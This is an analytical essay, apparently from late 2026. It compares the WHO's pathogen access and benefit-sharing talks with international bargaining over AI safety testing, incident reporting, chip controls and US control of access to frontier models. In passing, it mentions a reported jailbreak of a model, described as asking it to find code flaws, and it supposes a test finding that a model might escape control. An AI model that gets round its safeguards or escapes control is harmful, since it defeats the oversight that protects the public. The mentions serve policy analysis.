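Article 12 of the agreement extends the flu bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to aim to offer the WHO 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. If every manufacturer took part, the WHO would get nearly twice the share of vaccine that it has secured for a flu pandemic.

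Governments put off deciding how companies would come to participate and what countries would have to share, leaving both questions to the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex. No country can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is finished, an arrangement that *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls uncommon in international law. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, add that at least 60 countries then have to join before the agreement takes effect, which could take years.

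Holding up the whole treaty protects poorer countries from having to share first and bargain afterwards. It also denies everyone the treaty's other provisions until the two sides agree, which in theory should encourage them to settle.

Countries have not yet agreed on the annex. A working group began negotiating it in July 2025 and was supposed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May its members agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year. The pandemic talks have lasted about five years, by the account of Madeleine Heywood, an Australian diplomat who stepped down as a vice-chair in July.

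The most recent round ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported substantial progress on access and benefits, and the new French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, called the talks remarkably constructive. But News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) also notes that nine rounds have produced no agreement. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they still intend to have a text for the Assembly in May 2027.

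*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush "given the stakes involved", which helps explain the pace of the talks. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which sides with developing countries, and does not name the delegations. Still, their reluctance to hurry is what the theory of holding out predicts when governments are fixing terms that may last for decades. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, seemed to address the same problem in November, when he told negotiators that they did not need "a perfect system for all time".

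This record is strong evidence that a shared deadly danger does not make agreement easy, since the negotiating governments had all just been through a pandemic that killed millions of people. It is weaker evidence that they will never agree. They did adopt the main agreement, and scientists have kept sharing pathogens during the talks, so the lack of an annex harms each side less than a complete halt in sharing would.

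### What the two sides disagree about

A bloc of about 100 low- and middle-income countries wants guaranteed access to vaccines, treatments and tests in return for quickly sharing information on new pathogens, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (2026). Most richer countries want fast sharing with fewer conditions.

In July 2026 the African countries, joined by Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, proposed a *federated* model, and the European Union proposed a *hybrid* one. In *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Buder (2026) finds that the two models have a good deal in common. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts with manufacturers. They differ on who keeps the samples and data, and on when a company has to commit itself.

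| | Federated model (African group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and sequences stay | With the country, or with a regional centre | In laboratories and databases that the WHO coordinates or recognises |
| When a manufacturer signs a contract | Before it gets access | Before access, or later, or possibly never, depending on the country's choice |
| Who can use sequences | Registered users only | Anyone who accepts the terms of use, unless the country requires registration |
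| Sharing outside the system | Not allowed | Allowed |

In the federated model, a user registers once with a central catalogue, which sends each request to the country or regional centre that has the data. A manufacturer must accept that centre's terms and sign a contract with the WHO, promising to donate 10 percent of its products and supply another 10 percent at cost. The data would stay where it is held. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the proposal: "the analysis runs in place, and only the results leave".

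The African group answers the worry about speed by pointing to a European project that links genetic data in 22 countries and can answer a query in 5 to 30 minutes. The comparison is loose because that project handles human genomes, where researchers usually want a statistic about many patients and don't need to see any one person's DNA. The virus that causes COVID-19 has only about 30,000 genetic letters, and a company designing a vaccine needs the exact letters of at least one gene, so it would be asking for the data itself. It might get the data within minutes if it had already signed a contract, but otherwise it would have to negotiate first.

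The hybrid model lets the country that supplies a sample choose among three settings, which the European Union's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), compare to traffic lights. On green, the recipient signs a binding shipping agreement that covers matters such as laboratory safety but does not require it to share benefits. On orange, it must also commit to signing a benefit-sharing contract. On red, it gets nothing until it has signed that contract. The slides also say that no country would have to share openly.

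Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that the green setting, together with databases that allow anonymous use, breaks the agreement's promise to put access and benefits on an equal footing. Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that advocates stronger global health rules, thinks the hybrid model better reflects how scientists behave, as they used several databases with different rules in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. But Finch also wants enforceable duties to share benefits and permanent labels that show where data came from, which brings her closer to the African position.

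Choosing red gives a country little leverage if another country with the same virus chooses green. Suppose five countries have found the same virus, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of choosing green. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, and a company needs the virus from only one of them. If one country chooses green, the others can insist on contracts without affecting what the company does. Algeria, speaking for the African group in July, made much the same complaint about models that "leave open parallel channels". Cullinan (2026) reports in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* that the group also wants rules for products derived from shared sequences, so that companies cannot escape their obligations by altering what they received.

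Countries also disagree about how soon a government should have to report a pathogen. Many countries, most of them developed, want a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, and then to share it on request. The European Union worries that a country might otherwise not report a virus because it posed no immediate risk. Others reply that scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote animal populations that don't threaten anyone yet, and that a government should assess the risk before it has to report.

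Developing countries want benefits to start before an outbreak becomes a pandemic. The WHO can declare an international emergency over an outbreak that never spreads worldwide, as it did with Zika. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause such emergencies but did not want to promise products in return. One delegate from a developing country said that developing countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries rejected contracts and benefits at the early stages.

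This disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. The European Union's slides show binding obligations for participating manufacturers during an international emergency. Either other rich countries are less willing to support such obligations, or the ones the European Union has in mind are too small to satisfy the other side. In September, many delegations on both sides also favoured starting with a short list of pathogens, which would reduce what each side has to give.

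### Samples sent directly to the United States

The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is looking for another way to get samples. Under its September 2025 global health strategy, it negotiates health aid with one government at a time, mostly in Africa. Draft agreements that became public later that year asked governments to send samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens soon after detecting them, but did not guarantee them vaccines in return.

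Governments may accept terms from Washington that they would reject in Geneva, because much of this aid replaces American programmes they already depended on, including treatment for HIV. A government that refuses may end up with less than it had before. This weakens the advantage that a second buyer would normally give a seller, which is that a government able to get money for its clinics from Washington would need the annex less and could hold out for better terms in Geneva. Zimbabwe still broke off its talks with Washington in early 2026, objecting that it would be giving up samples with no assurance of access to the products made from them.

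The deals give the United States and its companies a better alternative to cooperating with the WHO. If American laboratories can get the virus directly, an American manufacturer has less reason to sign a WHO contract that requires it to hand over a fifth of its output.

Bilateral deals also affect countries that sign nothing. In the earlier example, suppose such deals raise each country's chance of sharing without conditions from 20 to 40 percent. The probability that at least one of the five does so then rises from 67 to 92 percent. Each government may gain from its own deal, but together they lose most of their bargaining power. This is a prisoner's dilemma among the countries that hold samples, and it helps explain why the African group wants a single route for everyone. It also strengthens Europe's argument that a closed system is unrealistic.

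Two things limit the damage. A government could also ask for vaccines in its bilateral deal, and the hybrid model explicitly leaves room for that. And a sample in a US government laboratory in Atlanta does not automatically reach a manufacturer in Europe or India. It is hard to tell how much the deals have weakened the bloc in practice, but in November the African group was still insisting that access and benefits were inseparable.

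### The case for separating vaccines from samples

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns for affordable medicines, shares the poorer countries' aim but thinks they have chosen the wrong way to achieve it. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), KEI's briefing for the September round, argues that control over samples gives unreliable leverage because companies can often find the pathogen elsewhere. Tying benefits to samples also hinders scientific collaboration, and it may be impossible to prove which sequence a company used.

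COVID-19 supports the point that holding virus samples gives little leverage over vaccine makers. A Chinese scientist put the virus's sequence online in January 2020, and the first vaccines went into production 66 days later, according to *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023). Finding the right virus is also only a small part of making a vaccine, so a company has good reason to spend a few weeks looking for another source rather than give up a fifth of its output.

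Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, offered the best reply. Its delegate argued that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share with confidence "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The argument has some force in ordinary times, because a large manufacturer that plans years ahead may well prefer a reliable supply of samples, with clear legal rights, to whatever it can download. This is probably one reason companies signed the flu contracts. The argument has much less force in an emergency, when a few weeks matter more to a company than a clean legal record and its own government is urging it to hurry.

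KEI's argument that the link slows science is weaker, at least as a general claim. The delays to seasonal flu vaccines came from national access laws that differed between countries. A standard contract that a company signs years before an outbreak need not delay anything. The risk of delay is low if a laboratory can send a sample immediately and settle the paperwork later, and higher if every new user must wait for a national centre to approve its request.

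It would be hard to prove whose virus a vaccine came from. Both models would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and sequence, but someone could remove the identifier from a sequence file. A company could also copy the sequence from another database or combine sequences from a dozen countries.

KEI therefore wants governments to act when a company needs permission to sell, because that is when they have most power over it. Under its proposal, any manufacturer that wants to register or sell pandemic products would have to show a binding agreement with the WHO to share them. A regulator would only have to check for the agreement, and it wouldn't matter where the virus came from. This would also be fairer to poor countries where the virus has not appeared, because they have no sample to trade but their people need the vaccine just as much.

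How well this works would depend on how many buyers took part. Suppose a company has exactly as many orders as it can fill, and signing the agreement would mean giving up 20 percent of its profitable sales. It does better by signing if the countries that require the agreement place more than 20 percent of its orders. But vaccine is scarce in a pandemic. If the company has twice as many orders as it can fill, it can refuse to sign, lose half of them and still sell everything it makes. Signing would leave it with 80 percent of its output to sell at full price, so it does better by signing only if refusing would leave it with orders for less than 80 percent of its output. For that to happen, the countries requiring the agreement must place more than 60 percent of all orders.

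The example ignores differences in price and the cost of making the donated doses, but it shows that KEI's method, like control over samples, weakens in a shortage. KEI's method fails only if many large buyers stay outside it, whereas a single alternative source can undo control over samples. KEI is right that control over permission to sell usually gives more leverage.

Poorer countries also mostly lack this leverage, because a small country that refuses to authorise a vaccine mainly hurts its own people. The European Union and other large markets would have to impose the condition, and their governments have spent years resisting binding obligations. They would also have to impose it before an emergency, perhaps when a company registers its ordinary vaccines, because no government is likely to withhold a life-saving vaccine from its own citizens until the manufacturer promises some to others.

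Poorer countries would be giving up their one bargaining chip in return for a promise that richer governments will regulate their own companies. After COVID-19, they have little reason to trust that promise. In November Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity. Algeria warned that "access by design and benefit by convenience", a phrase that closely echoes the title of Rourke's 2019 article, would not earn the trust of those who supply the pathogens.

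Governments could reduce this problem by putting both duties in the same treaty and having them start on the same day, so that no country had to share pathogens before the large markets had changed their laws. But a company that refused to sign could still sell its entire output in the United States. Two doses for each of the country's roughly 340 million people would come to 680 million, more than many manufacturers could make in a year.

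## What states would demand in return for AI safety cooperation

Indonesia had virus samples that countries with vaccines needed, and it needed their vaccines. In AI, the same countries tend to have both the models that outside testers want to examine and the products that other countries want to use. American companies own many of the frontier models and sell such products, and China has its own models and products. Most other governments have little of either, so it is less obvious what they could withhold or what anyone would give them for it.

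### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They suggest that UN members explore a new institution to set standards and make verification possible. They say these measures should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

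The signers range from Germany and Canada to Kenya, South Africa and Moldova. By the next day 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Few signers have a frontier developer of their own, and a government gives up little by demanding compulsory tests of models that foreign companies build.

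Seven weeks later France issued the Paris Call, which both governments and companies could sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as the first signers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by 10 November. By then, three of the large countries missing in September had accepted a common text, but the United States, China and India still had not.

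| | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Mandatory before release | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Test results | No commitment to publish | Signers publish non-sensitive findings and set up a shared public repository |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Better reporting and common categories; signers will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
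| Help for other countries | Access to capacity, expertise and evaluation in every region | Evaluation methods and results that are easier to compare and obtain |
| New international body | UN members should explore one | None proposed |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the Paris Call is too weak. This criticism is fair on testing, and the milder wording may be one reason companies signed. But the Paris Call is the more specific text on sharing results. Its main weakness there is the word "non-sensitive", because the findings other governments most need, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, are usually sensitive.

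At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and said that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so a successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

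Participants in Barbados also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The proposal is the closest AI equivalent so far to Indonesia's demand for vaccines, but in Xinhua's account nobody made it a condition for sharing information.

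### Four groups and their outside options

Public statements show what governments are willing to ask for jointly. What each government could get in a negotiation also depends on what it can offer and how well it would do without a deal.

| | What it could contribute | What it wants | What it can do without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Access to frontier models, test results, incident reports | Security, foreign customers, influence over standards | Test its own companies' models and work with chosen allies |
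| China | Access to unreleased models, incident reports, experience of compulsory testing | Relief from chip controls, a larger role for the UN, influence over standards | Regulate at home and build its own partnerships |
| Allies with testing capacity | Skilled testers, new methods, second opinions | Reliable access to frontier models, a say in the rules | Build up their own capacity or make side deals with Washington |
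| Countries that mainly use AI built elsewhere | Reports from local use, tests in local languages, support for common rules | Computing power, training, a voice | Buy from whichever supplier offers the best terms |

The United States has the best alternative to cooperation. Its government can examine American models without foreign permission, and it can choose its partners. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a November *Financial Times* report that Washington and eight partners had agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. But the United States can't see accidents inside Chinese laboratories, and its testers may miss failures that appear only in other languages or in unfamiliar local systems.

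Washington also wants other countries to choose American AI over Chinese AI. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from the Dutch institute Clingendael, describes both powers as seeking global influence through technology and by setting standards. A government with this aim may refuse to adopt a rival's testing standard even if the standard is good.

Chinese proposals give more weight to development and the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative, its later Action Plan and its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, itself recommends a global system centred on the UN, with fairer access to AI for all countries. Its report is not a statement of Chinese policy. The contributors included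 many Chinese companies and research institutes as well as foreign experts, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the work.

A UN-centred system would suit China's principles and also help it bargain. Developing countries have most of the votes there, and many of them want the help with AI that China says it supports. The proposed organisation would also give Beijing a forum for cooperation if talks with Washington failed.

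Allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands can offer a second opinion on models that American companies and agencies might judge too kindly. In return, they mainly want reliable access. On 12 June 2026 an American export decision led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all users worldwide. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, confirmed to the Dutch parliament that users in the Netherlands had lost access because of a purely American decision, with no European say and no appeal.

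The Dutch response shows how an ally can improve its outside option. Four days after the shutdown, Klos and Dassen's *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026) proposed that the government work with European partners on the computing power, research and talent needed for frontier models. The government also seeks stronger European AI capacity (the Government of the Netherlands' *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026)). But the Netherlands also moved closer to Washington that summer by joining an alliance on AI and chips (the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026)). It then signed both the September statement and the Paris Call. Britain has been looking for partners too, and in November it agreed with Norway to cooperate on computing power, AI security and international governance (the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway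 Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Few allies have as much bargaining power as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. An ally that could offer only test results would have much less, because its testers usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

Countries that mainly use AI built elsewhere have the weakest bargaining position on risk information. If a hospital in Kenya discovered that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili, the developer would want to know, but it might already have the conversation in its records, or journalists might report the failure. The World Internet Conference cites figures from an OECD monitor in which documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Anyone can read about these incidents without the consent of the country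 where they happened.

These countries have more leverage as customers. If the United States and China both want a government to adopt their systems, that government can ask each for computing power or training and take the better offer. But this bargaining has little to do with safety, since a government could get a good deal on data centres without ever sharing an incident report.

### Chip controls as a price for cooperation

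American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, and relief from them is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing. The World Internet Conference argues that such controls reflect zero-sum thinking and make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. It also argues that they have failed to stop AI from spreading and may erode the technological lead of the countries that impose them. But if the controls did so little, lifting them would not be worth much to China, so the complaint makes more sense if they are holding Chinese developers back.

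An example shows when linking chip controls to safety cooperation would be worthwhile. Suppose that exchanging incident warnings gives each government a benefit of 20 and a loss of 5 from reduced secrecy, so that both gain 15. Beijing then refuses to exchange warnings unless Washington relaxes the chip controls. The table compares a large relaxation, from which China would gain 60 and the United States would lose 50, with a small one, from which China would gain 12 and the United States would lose 10.

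| | China's gain | American gain |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Warnings only | 15 | 15 |
| Warnings and a small relaxation | 27 | 5 |
| Warnings and a large relaxation | 75 | −35 |

The United States would rather have no deal than accept the large relaxation, so if China insisted on it, both sides would lose the 15 they could have had. With the small relaxation, the United States still does slightly better than with no deal, and China does much better than with warnings alone. China therefore has a reason to hold out for the small relaxation, even though it also wants the warnings, and the United States has a reason to wait for China to drop the demand.

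The large relaxation could still work as part of a bigger bargain. It adds more to China's gain than it takes from the United States, so both would benefit if China offered something worth more than 35 to the United States and gave up less than 75 in return. Inspections of China's largest data centres might meet both conditions. But the two countries would then have to complete an extremely difficult negotiation before they could exchange warnings.

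Chip relief would also help Chinese companies build more powerful models. If Washington thinks that this raises the chance of a catastrophe, it will weigh the extra danger against the benefits of cooperation. Vaccines never had this drawback, because a dose doesn't make the country that receives it more likely to start a pandemic.

### Protection is harder to sell than information

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider whether AI safety has the features of a public good. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Public goods tend to attract too little investment because each company or country is tempted to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding.

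Many can share a *club good*, such as a satellite network, but unlike with a public good, its owner can keep others out. Test results and incident reports fit this description, because a holder can send them to five governments and refuse a sixth. The protection that results from sharing them is mostly a public good. If an American company learns from a test that its model might escape control, and fixes the problem, people in Kenya are safer whether or not their government saw the result.

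The United States has so much at stake that it may test its own models whatever other countries do. Blomquist and colleagues call such an actor a *privileged group*, the economist Mancur Olson's term for those who gain enough from a public good to provide it without help. This weakens the bargaining position of countries outside the frontier, which can't easily threaten to withhold their contribution if the work would go ahead without it.

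It also means that a country left out of the pool may lose less than one left without vaccines, at least when the danger comes from a distant laboratory. But if the danger comes from how AI is used locally, the country needs the information itself, because a bank can't guard against a weakness in its AI system that nobody has told it about.

A great power acting alone will probably choose standards that suit itself, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that uncoordinated decisions could worsen the race between powers. American testing also would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety rules should not hold back development in poorer countries, which gives those countries another reason to want a say in those rules.

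### Paying with AI's benefits

If safety alone doesn't bring governments into an agreement, the countries that lead in AI could offer them faster access to its economic and social benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines ways to do this. A leading state could share resources for developing AI (such as computing power, data and expertise), access to finished systems, or money, for example from company profits or tax revenue.

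People support benefit-sharing for different reasons. Some want faster growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Leading states may want allies, customers and support for their preferred rules. These aims can conflict. Dennis and colleagues point out that a powerful state could use the benefits to pressure a weaker one. That would defeat the purpose for anyone who cares about the weaker state's independence, but it might please a government seeking influence.

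A leading state can encourage safety by offering the benefits only to countries that follow agreed safety rules, much as the PIP Framework makes companies promise something in return for viruses. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, gives examples of such deals. In one, allies get monitored access to unreleased American models and in return take steps at home to stop the spread of AI weapons. In another, a competitor gets AI systems useful mainly for defence, and in exchange it stops some high-risk development and doesn't steal American models.

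The essay's precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and strengthened its alliances. The comparison supports deals with allies better than deals with rivals, because the Soviet Union rejected the plan and kept its satellites out of it.

Ordinary access to AI may also be too common to win a state's cooperation. Dennis and colleagues note that products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are already available in most countries. A government won't change its laws in return for something its citizens can buy. The offer would have to be something the market does not provide, such as early access, computing power below cost, or a promise that nobody will suddenly switch the service off.

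### Benefits that spread danger

The most serious objection to this plan is that sharing benefits can also spread dangerous abilities. Dennis and colleagues list this among the main problems with benefit-sharing, along with the risk of intensifying competition between developers. How much danger a benefit adds depends on its form.

| Benefit | Could it help the recipient to build or misuse dangerous AI? | Could the provider take it back? |
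|---|---|---|
| Money | Only indirectly | It could stop future payments |
| Monitored access over the internet | Somewhat, though the provider can filter requests | Yes, at any time |
| A model that the recipient can download | Yes, because users can remove its safeguards | No |
| Chips in the recipient's own data centre | Yes, if there are enough of them | Not easily |
| A say in how developers test their models | Very little | Yes, by ignoring the advice |

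The benefits that are safest for the provider are mostly those the recipient has least reason to trust. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering older or more specialised models, limiting how fast they run, and keeping the ability to cut off access. Each precaution makes the offer safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient. After June 2026, a Dutch minister would hardly accept a permanent obligation as a fair exchange for access that Washington can end overnight.

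Trading concessions for a state's cooperation makes the world safer only if the cooperation removes more risk than the concessions add. Suppose one country's cooperation would lower the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. If the concessions spread dangerous abilities enough to add 0.2 percentage points, the deal still lowers the probability to 1.7 percent. If they add 0.6 points, the probability rises to 2.1 percent, which is higher than it would be without the deal.

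For most countries that mainly use AI, both numbers are small. A regional pool with a basic supply of computing power would help universities and start-ups but would not produce a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues think that governments could start immediately with digital infrastructure and AI tools for development, which carry little risk. The objection is weak against benefits like these, but the safety argument for them is also weak because these countries' cooperation would not reduce the danger by much. Growth and fairness are better reasons to help them.

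China's cooperation could reduce the danger more than any other country's except America's, but the benefits it would value most, such as advanced chips or the best American models, would also increase its power the most. *Sharing the AI Windfall* calls providing such benefits *power-sharing*, to distinguish it from sharing ordinary benefits, which leave the balance of power between two countries roughly unchanged. According to the essay, ordinary benefits probably wouldn't be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China would fear that the United States might break its promises and keep the technology to itself.

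Governments could make such promises more believable by moving in small, reversible steps, or by depositing valuable assets that they would lose if they broke the agreement. This might work for a while, but the essay concedes that a country with a large enough lead in AI could eventually break almost any agreement with few consequences. Other governments may refuse to sign if they expect that. Benefits therefore look like a promising way to bring in allies and smaller states, though it is doubtful that they would end a race between the two leaders.

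Help with testing avoids much of this difficulty. The September signers asked for it, among other things, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends giving more countries usable evaluation tools and case studies. A country that can test AI systems benefits from doing so and begins to produce risk information that others can use. Tests for the most dangerous abilities would still need protection.

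### A prediction without a clear case

There is no well-known case of a state withholding AI safety information to win a share of AI's benefits. The September statement and the Paris Call set out what governments want, but neither contains a threat to withhold anything. The idea that a country will withhold information about AI incidents, as Indonesia withheld bird flu samples, is therefore a prediction. The United States and China agreed on incident warnings in September while American chip controls were still in force, which is some evidence against the prediction.

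If a state does withhold safety information to get something in return, it is more likely to be China than a poor country. China has information that nobody else can supply, and it badly wants something that Washington controls. A poor country whose incident reports resemble everyone else's would get little for withholding them. Even China's leverage is limited, because anyone can download many Chinese companies' models, and foreign testers can examine those without permission.

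A real case might also be hard to recognise. Indonesia refused openly, but a government could send its reports late, or leave out the useful parts, and blame its secrecy laws. Others may have nothing to send. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent (seven at most) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If one of the other 17 or more sends no reports, it has most likely collected none.

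## Government control over who may test AI models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models until American agencies had tested them. This is the closest parallel in AI to a government withholding virus samples. But the United States is not known to have demanded anything in return, and it was withholding access from a close ally. Over the preceding summer, Washington had gained much more influence over who could use the most capable American models.

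### The June export order

Until then, governments had tested frontier models by agreement with the companies that built them. In an early account of its work, the British institute, AISI, listed several pre-release tests and the beginnings of joint testing with its American counterpart. Anthropic and OpenAI had held similar agreements with the American government since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

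On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not create any compulsory licensing of new models. It does not mention foreign testers, but a foreign institute could at best be one of the other partners, and would get a model after the American government did.

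Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, alongside the American government and private testers, but the order covered its British staff too.

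Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The one method it had heard about amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. Reuters later obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The two accounts are compatible, since the government can name the people it fears without describing how they would get around the safeguards.

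The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the most likely basis to be a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one that covered foreigners everywhere. The letter that ended the controls supports this interpretation of the legal basis. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes it as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, including "deemed" exports, the term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

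Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos returned first to a group of American organisations, with foreign partners to follow. Baran reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

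OpenAI had avoided an order by agreeing to the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government approved a wider launch in July.

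### A voluntary framework with secret rules

By then it was unclear who chose the first users of new models. Two unnamed people told CNBC that the government now decided which organisations got early access (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). An unnamed White House official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). Both statements could be literally true, because a company can make the formal decision while expecting trouble if it ignores the government's wishes.

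On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that they apply only to closed models, not to models that anyone can download. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

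*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. The executive order probably couldn't have set up compulsory licensing, as Just Security pointed out, because it cites no law that would allow this. Any pressure on companies therefore has to come from other powers, such as export controls.

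The critics have good evidence that the government influenced two important releases. Because the rules are secret, it is harder to tell how the system treats other developers or what would happen to one that refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers don't join.

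### Keeping new models from the British institute

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The British institute did not receive access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add others, including foreign ones.

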